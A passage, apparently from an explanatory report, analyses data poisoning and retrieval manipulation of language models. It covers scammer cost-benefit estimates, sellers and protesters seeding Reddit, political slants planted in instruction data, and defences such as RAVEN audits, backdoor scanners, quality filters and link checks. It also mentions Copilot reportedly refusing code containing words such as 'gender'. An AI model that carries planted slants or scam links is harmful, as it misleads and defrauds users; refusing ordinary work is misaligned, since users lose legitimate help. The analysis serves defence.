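| Average loss | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Days the link works | 3 | 3 |
| Expected takings | $270 | $1,350 |
| Cost of the attempt | $5,000 | $500 |
| Expected result | −$4,730 | +$850 |

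The share of users who lose money and the average loss affect both columns equally, so they determine whether a scam is profitable but have little effect on which method is more profitable. At the livestream rate, both methods would lose money.

Whether poisoning pays depends mostly on its chance of success and how long the link lasts. Even with a 1% chance of success, poisoning would bring in $10,620 and make a profit if the link lasted 118 days instead of three. But the retrieval attack would bring in $53,100 over the same period. Under these assumptions, poisoning can't earn more than retrieval unless its chance of success is above 5%. At 10%, it does better if the link survives for more than ten days.

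The comparison understates the advantage of retrieval, because a scammer could try it dozens of times while waiting for one model to be trained. It also treats the two methods as separate, although a crawler may collect pages planted for retrieval for next year's training set, at no extra cost to the scammer. Scam links in training data are therefore more likely to come from ordinary spam than from a plan to poison a model.

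### Sellers can wait, but they don't need to

A company that sells a real product has a permanent website and a name it wants people to remember. It could benefit for as long as people use a model that has learned to recommend its brand, so a delay of several months matters less to it than to a scammer. The company would also be easier to identify, and could lose customers if people found out about the poisoning.

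In practice, sellers also seem to prefer the quicker method. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that companies selling peptides, injectable compounds popular with people who experiment on their own health, have spammed a Reddit forum for these people. Reddit is a good target because it is among the sources chatbots cite most, according to company executives and outside studies mentioned in Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

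According to forum moderators cited by Jacobs in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, companies start discussions that look like ordinary questions and work their brand names into the replies, sometimes with help from real users they pay or otherwise reward. The article's subheading refers to training AI to recommend a product, but the moderators were complaining about AI search engines that draw on Reddit for their answers.

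The spam also hurt the sellers, as well as honest users, because the moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone treatments and moved those subjects into weekly threads. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026).

Much of this business is open and respectable. Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie* mentions Profound, a startup that helps brands influence what ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini write about them. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that such work "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

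### A political slant doesn't expire

Political messaging avoids most of the scammer's problems. It doesn't need a link, so no one can stop it by taking down a website. A hostile remark about abortion will also be as useful to an opponent of abortion next year as it is today.

A government can also wait for years. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) expect foreign governments to have strong reasons to influence what models write about elections and geopolitical disputes. Exposure may not stop them. The German edition of the Pravda network was still publishing in June 2026, nearly a year after the EU sanctioned the network's founder.

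A movement that expects to argue about abortion for decades has a stronger reason to try data poisoning than an election campaign, which has less time. To influence Claude Fable 5.1 before the American elections of November 2026, a campaign would have had to publish its material by June, with no control over whether Anthropic used it. A scandal shortly before the vote could also hurt the campaign more than a slight slant in a chatbot's answers could help it.

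Political attackers get even less feedback than scammers, because they can check what a chatbot writes but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The return is therefore nearly impossible to calculate, but the same is true of much political advertising, which campaigns still buy.

### Protesters who want chatbots to fail

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a movement that aims to make future models unreliable by feeding them enough false or corrupted training data. Some supporters hope this will discourage companies from collecting creative work and building larger models.

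The best-known group is the Reddit forum r/PoisonAI, which AdNews calls r/poison. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, though a few days earlier Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) reported 34,000 users. Its anonymous moderator told Exame that hatred of generative AI was the only reason for creating it.

In June, members spread a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him. The AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo then presented his death as fact, relying on Reddit posts and a fake local news site. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted in Exame, said the system had accurately summarised material that people had deliberately falsified. The system retrieved this material through search, so no model had to be trained on it.

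A later joke worked less well. The group invented a "Dr. Poi Sonai", and Google's AI answer correctly called him a fictional character and an internet meme. It still added details to the joke and listed a site for booking medical appointments among its sources.

Protesters have little to lose, can wait indefinitely, and benefit from publicity. Reddit has taken no action against the forum because it considers the posts obvious satire. But publicity also helps developers identify which forum to leave out of their training data, and false stories about a president compete with a huge amount of honest reporting. TechRadar points out that commercial chatbots are hard to damage because companies filter their data heavily. It considers the specialised models that hospitals, banks and government agencies use to be at greater risk, because these often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

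### Developers and insiders already have access

A developer that wants to slant its own model faces none of the obstacles that stop an outsider, because it chooses the data, sees the results before release and can try again. It could also write the slant into the chatbot's standing instructions, which is cheaper than training, although users sometimes extract those instructions.

An employee acting alone might escape notice for longer by planting training examples than by changing the model's instructions, because colleagues are more likely to read a short set of instructions than every training example. But the employee would risk dismissal and possibly prosecution, and would need a strong political motive or a buyer willing to pay a lot.

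The software writer Baldur Bjarnason is more worried about the companies themselves. In *Poisoning for propaganda* (2025), he argued that the large American AI companies had become so close to the government that they might slant their models to please it. His example was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose users complained that it stopped working on code containing words such as "gender". Because censorship like that is easy to notice, he expected companies to prefer poisoning, which would make a model write negatively about a chosen word without refusing to answer.

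He offers no evidence that any company has done this. But his claim that a few examples would be enough is more plausible for a developer than for an outsider, because a developer fully controls its own instruction data. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, 26 poisoned examples in the instruction data made about a quarter of a small model's answers about Joe Biden negative.

### Could a slant pass for ordinary bias?

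A political attacker could also deny the attack. Bjarnason argues that even if a model answered every question about feminism in a hostile tone, this wouldn't prove poisoning, because without the training data nobody could be sure that the model hadn't picked up the hostility from ordinary text. A scammer couldn't use that excuse, because a link that steals coins is plainly fraudulent wherever the model learned it.

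He is largely right about proof, because an outsider can count hostile answers but can't tell from the count why the model gives them. Both sides of the abortion debate already complain about slanted chatbots that nobody is known to have poisoned, so a slant caused by poisoning would hardly stand out.

The experiments on Alpaca suggest that a slant is easiest to deny on the topics where it is hardest to plant. The poisoned models were hostile about abortion far less often than about OpenAI. But the clean model was already negative about abortion some of the time, so one hostile answer from the poisoned model would have given a user no reason to suspect anything. A model that suddenly criticised OpenAI in nearly three quarters of its answers about the company would be much harder to explain away.

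That pattern did not hold for praise. Poisoning roughly doubled the share of favourable answers about abortion, a topic on which the clean model was often favourable anyway. If real attacks work the same way, a campaigner who promotes a position could get a strong effect and still plausibly deny the poisoning, while one who opposes a position might have to accept a weaker effect. Planting harsher examples than Yan and colleagues did might strengthen that effect, though.

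The abortion result is a bigger problem for another of Bjarnason's claims, that a company could make a model "always" cast a chosen word in a bad light. None of the attacks on Alpaca came close to doing so every time. A company with full control of training could slant a model more heavily than the researchers did, but a heavier slant would look less like an accident.

Denial also works only until a document contradicts it. Clock Tower X had to make its "GPT framing" clause public. A company that slanted its own model would not have to disclose that, but its staff would know and could reveal it.

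## Can it be noticed, prevented or undone?

Users will probably notice a planted scam link, and one confirmed report is enough to start an investigation.

A slant on abortion is much harder to notice because clean models also write some hostile answers. A tester has to compare the model's share of hostile answers with that of an unslanted model, and people disagree about what that share should be.

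### A slant needs a baseline

Measuring a difference between two models is fairly easy. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about n answers from each model:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hostile answers from the two models. When Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca, the share of negative answers about abortion rose from 10% to 32%. About 50 answers from each model would usually reveal a difference that large. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 1,800 answers from each, which software can still collect and classify quickly.

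The formula requires a clean model for comparison, which a developer usually doesn't have. The developer could use the previous version of its chatbot, but legitimate changes to post-training also affect the tone of answers, and the older version may have learned from the same planted pages.

The tester could instead compare topics within one model, but even clean models give more negative answers about some subjects than others. Clean Alpaca gave negative answers about Donald Trump 35.5% of the time and never about Joe Biden. A gap between two politicians is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

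### Comparing one model with four others

*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes RAVEN, an audit that compares a model's answers with those of other models. It looks for questions on which one model always gives the same answer and most other models disagree with it. The audit requires no access to weights or training data, so outsiders can run it on commercial chatbots.

The researchers chose 12 sensitive topics, including immigration, vaccination, feminism and Tesla, but not abortion. They covered three perspectives on each topic, such as support, opposition and neutrality, and wrote ten questions for each perspective. GPT-4o and four smaller open models each answered all 360 questions six times. GPT-4o mini then grouped each model's six answers by meaning, putting two answers together only if each implied the other.

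Min and colleagues measured how much the six answers varied with a quantity called semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same thing and about 0.45 if one of them differs. RAVEN flagged only questions with an entropy of 0.3 or less, so all six answers had to agree. At least 60% of the other models also had to disagree with that answer, which means three of the four. The researchers then ranked the flagged cases by a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

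suspicion = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when all six answers agree. Divergence depends on how many of the other models disagree and how strongly.

RAVEN flagged 14 of the 1,800 combinations of model and question, across nine of the 12 topics. Mistral 7B's answer to whether philosophical principles could justify uncertainty about vaccines got the maximum score. It stated that no valid arguments existed, while other models' answers mentioned scepticism and the precautionary principle. GPT-4o's answer that a cautious, middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings got the same score, while other models' answers acknowledged trade-offs.

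The team also tested RAVEN on models it had deliberately biased. It fine-tuned the four open models on 100 hostile answers about a public figure (not named in the paper) and 100 balanced answers on other subjects. Between 73% and 88% of the models' answers about that person were then negative. RAVEN flagged all the questions about the person for two of the models, 83.3% for the third and 71.4% for the fourth.

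This was an easy test, because half the training examples were slanted, compared with 1% in the main experiments on Alpaca. RAVEN could miss a weaker attack because it requires six matching answers. If 44.5% of a model's answers were hostile, as poisoned Alpaca's were about Biden, and each answer were independent, all six would be hostile less than 1% of the time. Some questions draw hostile answers more reliably than others, so RAVEN would probably catch the attack more often than that. It would still be a poor way to find a scam link that appears in 15% of answers.

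### How many alarms would be false?

Nobody is known to have poisoned the five ordinary models, but RAVEN found something suspicious in most of the topics. Its 12 highest-scoring cases involved nine of the 60 combinations of model and topic, or 15%. If a developer audited its model on 1,000 sensitive topics, one of which an attacker had poisoned, that rate would produce about 150 false alarms along with the real case. The true number is uncertain because nobody has established why the models gave the suspicious answers.

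In one flagged case, an unmodified Llama 3.1 answered negatively about the same public figure the team used in its poisoning test. An investigator who didn't know the model's history could easily have mistaken this for an attack.

RAVEN does not check facts, so it would also flag a model that gave a correct answer when most others were wrong. Min and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason for human review and say that proving manipulation would require other evidence, such as records of the training data.

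RAVEN can also miss a slant that comes from poisoned web pages. Many developers train on Common Crawl, so the same planted pages could slant several models at once. Their answers would then match, and RAVEN would classify the slant as a feature of the training data or of society. It is better suited to finding a slant in one developer's instruction data than one spread across the web.

Generating and analysing all 10,800 answers for the audit took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer could repeat it for each new model. The audit would only cover topics that somebody had thought to include.

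### Why searching for a hidden string doesn't help much

Other detection methods try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. It makes a model reproduce text memorised from training, then searches that text for suspicious strings (The Hacker News, 2026). It checks whether each string causes the unusual internal activity and outputs that a trigger tends to cause, then ranks the likely triggers. The scanner needs access to the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a proprietary model.

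The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

This method is poorly suited to finding topic triggers. The word "abortion" is not suspicious in itself, and a model will have memorised plenty of honest text that contains it. A political slant also has no fixed output for the scanner to look for. The scanner might do better with a scam link, because the planted pages would all repeat the same address, which the model could have memorised.

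Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's main assumption, that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned examples, on a trigger based on meaning. Their main example was a model that quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. When they tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, so a scanner that depends on memorised text would have little of it to use.

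The researchers' own method doesn't need a trigger string. They fine-tune a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They use roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the subjects on which their activations differ most.

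The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort backdoor, general prompts about Harry Potter showed a difference 6.06 standard deviations above average, even though they didn't contain the trigger. An investigator could therefore learn roughly where to look without guessing the exact trigger. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the test easier than a real search.

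This method has trouble with common topics for a different reason. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts include questions that trigger the payload, the imitation may learn the payload too, and the difference between the two models disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues say their approach fails in that situation. If one prompt in 500 concerned cryptocurrency, the set would contain about 20 such prompts. Nobody has tested whether 20 are enough to hide a crypto backdoor. A developer could remove crypto questions from the set, but the two models might then differ on crypto for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

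In the closest test to one for political slant, the researchers checked two Chinese models for censorship of topics sensitive in China. Prompts on those topics stood out clearly in Qwen2.5, at 5.01 standard deviations, but not in DeepSeek, at 0.85. The Qwen result cannot show that anyone deliberately trained the model to behave that way. All the models in the study had only 7 to 9 billion weights.

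### A quality filter that missed the mild examples

A developer can also try to remove poisoned examples before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example in the poisoned Alpaca datasets and discarded those below a threshold. They expected the poisoned examples to score low because the slanted answers followed an instruction that didn't appear in the request.

Each dataset had 52,002 examples, about 520 of them poisoned. Filtering left roughly 9,200 examples in each. The table shows how much poison was left. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

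| Attack | Poisoned examples left | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | About 3 | 0.03% |
| Extra line in Python code | About 6 | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | About 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | About 14 | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | About 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | About 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | About 106 | 1.14% |

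In the first four cases, models trained on the filtered data showed about as much of the planted behaviour as a clean model. The filter weakened the other three attacks but didn't stop them.

In those three cases, the filter hardly distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. It removed 88% of the poisoned examples that were negative about abortion, but also 82% of the clean data. Poisoned examples that were favourable about Biden were slightly more likely to pass than clean ones, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. Praise for a politician can be a good answer to a question about his achievements, so a filter based on quality won't necessarily remove it.

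The filter also discarded about 42,000 clean examples in each dataset. That may not matter much, since the rating method comes from an earlier project that aimed to train a better Alpaca on less data. But a developer that wants broad coverage of unusual subjects might not accept that loss, and removing clean examples on a topic also removes some of the data that counteracts poison there.

A scam link in an otherwise helpful answer could pass a quality filter too. The line of code was easy to catch because it was unrelated to the request, but a wallet recommendation would fit a question about wallets. It makes more sense to extract every link from the training data and check it separately.

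### Comments, sources and old copies of pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes, but does not test, three ways to catch planted comments that whole-page filters miss.

A developer could separate comments from the main text when it extracts a page, then either discard them or filter them more strictly. Discarding them all would stop attackers from using comments to plant links or slanted text. But it would also remove advice, corrections and arguments from people who don't publish articles, along with most of the content on forums.

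The developer could also give less weight to pages from sites that accept comments without an account. This would reduce the influence of an attack while keeping some of the honest discussion, but it would also penalise small sites whose open comment sections nobody has abused.

The developer could compare copies of a page from different dates and look more closely at comments added since the last crawl. Most new comments are honest, so this check only narrows the search. A stronger sign of poisoning would be the same link or claim appearing on thousands of unrelated pages between two crawls.

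Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and removing repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web.

None of these measures would stop someone who publishes on their own sites, as the Pravda network and the Hanover Institute do. In those cases, a developer has to judge whether the publisher can be trusted.

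### When does filtering become censorship?

Filtering out scams raises few objections. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest that developers keep some information about widespread scams, with suitable context, but leave out extensive repetition of them. A model needs information about giveaway scams to warn people about them, but removing excess copies of the same false promise takes away nothing useful.

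Another suggested defense is to give extra weight to authoritative sources on sensitive topics. This works reasonably well for factual medical questions, such as whether studies support abortion pill "reversal", but it doesn't settle whether abortion should be legal. A developer that removed the websites of crisis pregnancy centers from its training data would also remove sincere arguments that millions of people accept, and could create the kind of slant it was trying to prevent.

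Ferentinos and colleagues want developers to be cautious about interfering with political topics, because models should reflect authentic political discussion. One cautious approach is to filter by behaviour rather than opinion, removing copied articles, invented experts and sites that conceal who runs them. This could still exclude honest people, since members of a movement often share the same text openly and some dissidents have good reasons to hide their names.

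Ferentinos and colleagues also recommend flagging subjects that are discussed mainly on obscure websites. Pravda pages filled data voids of this kind. Flagging such subjects would help developers find the narrow questions on which planted text has the least competition, but it would also flag many harmless hobbies and local disputes.

### Checking a link before the user sees it

Checking web addresses against lists of known scam sites works whether the model learned a link from poisoned training data, retrieved it or made it up. The operator can remove a matching link or warn the user, and can update the list immediately without retraining the model.

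Lists of malicious sites always lag behind new scams, but the delay matters less for links a model learned in training than for pages it retrieves while answering. A page planted for retrieval can send users to a site that opened yesterday, while a link learned in training would be at least two months old by the time a recent commercial model reached users. Security services detect most phishing domains sooner than that, but a site that hasn't yet harmed anyone may still be missing from every list.

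For risky requests, an operator could reverse the check and show only addresses from a list of verified companies. A chatbot asked for a crypto wallet or a bank's login page would then never display a domain that isn't on the list. Honest new companies would be left out until someone verified them.

Link checks don't protect everyone. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may not have link-checking software. A model could also name a fraudulent service without giving its address, and the user might then find the site through a search engine. An operator can also check names and phone numbers against lists, but exact matching works less well on names.

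An operator could have a second model check answers about abortion for slant, but that model would need its own standard of fairness and might have been trained on the same web pages. Yan and colleagues tried instructing poisoned models to answer accurately and avoid bias. The instruction had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca, but in GPT-3.5 it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

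### Can a developer repair a poisoned model?

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* draws this conclusion from earlier experiments and notes that more specialised training has worked better. In one such method, targeted latent adversarial training, a developer alters the model's internal activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave properly anyway. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the developers didn't know the trigger.

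A backdoor triggered by a topic should be easier to remove than one triggered by a hidden string, because a developer can include the topic in new training data. If users report a scam link in answers about crypto, the developer can write several hundred honest answers on that topic. Yan and colleagues halved the slant against Biden by mixing in as many honest examples as poisoned ones. But they added those examples during the original training, and adding them afterwards might work better or worse.

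A developer can use almost any honest answer as an example to train a model out of giving a scam link, because the aim is only to make the scam address improbable. If the model has a political slant on abortion, the developer first has to decide what a fair answer looks like, and the model will learn that judgement from the examples.

If further training fails, the developer can remove the planted text and train again. If that text was in the instruction or preference data, the developer only has to repeat post-training, which uses far less text than pretraining. Removing poison from web data may mean training a new model from scratch, as Graf and colleagues point out.

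Retraining also works only if developers can find the planted text. They can search the data for an exact scam address, but by then they would probably have blocked the link and have little reason to pay for a new model. A political slant may be worth removing completely, but it has no unique string to search for, and the pages that caused it may look like sincere opinion.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

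### What does the law require?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, which it explicitly calls data poisoning. Once it applies, this requirement will cover systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and influencing elections. A general chatbot that answers questions about crypto or abortion would not usually count as high-risk.

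The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document where their training data came from, how they filtered it and what they did to detect unsuitable sources (Article 53 and Annex XI). Regulators can request this documentation, but developers only have to publish a summary of the training content, which may not show whether they checked for poisoned data.

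Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A poisoned link that emptied many users' wallets might count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes serious harm to property. A mild political slant would be much harder to fit. The Act doesn't require developers to test for planted slants on particular topics or to publish the results.

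American law mainly targets the person behind a fraud. The federal wire-fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money through false claims sent electronically across state lines, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would apply to a scammer who poisoned a model to steal cryptocurrency just as it applies to an email scammer, and prosecutors would not have to show that the scheme succeeded.

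Consumer-protection law covers some commercial cases. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include taking payment for a chatbot's recommendations while presenting them as impartial. The commission's rule on fake reviews also forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. That could apply to a seller that builds such a site to influence chatbots, even if no model learns from it.

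Political persuasion mostly falls outside these laws. The First Amendment protects much one-sided and even false political speech, and the Federal Trade Commission generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits, which many crisis pregnancy centers are. An American group that published thousands of pages for or against abortion, hoping models would learn from them, would probably break no federal law. A group working for a foreign government would have to register and disclose its contracts, as Clock Tower X did.
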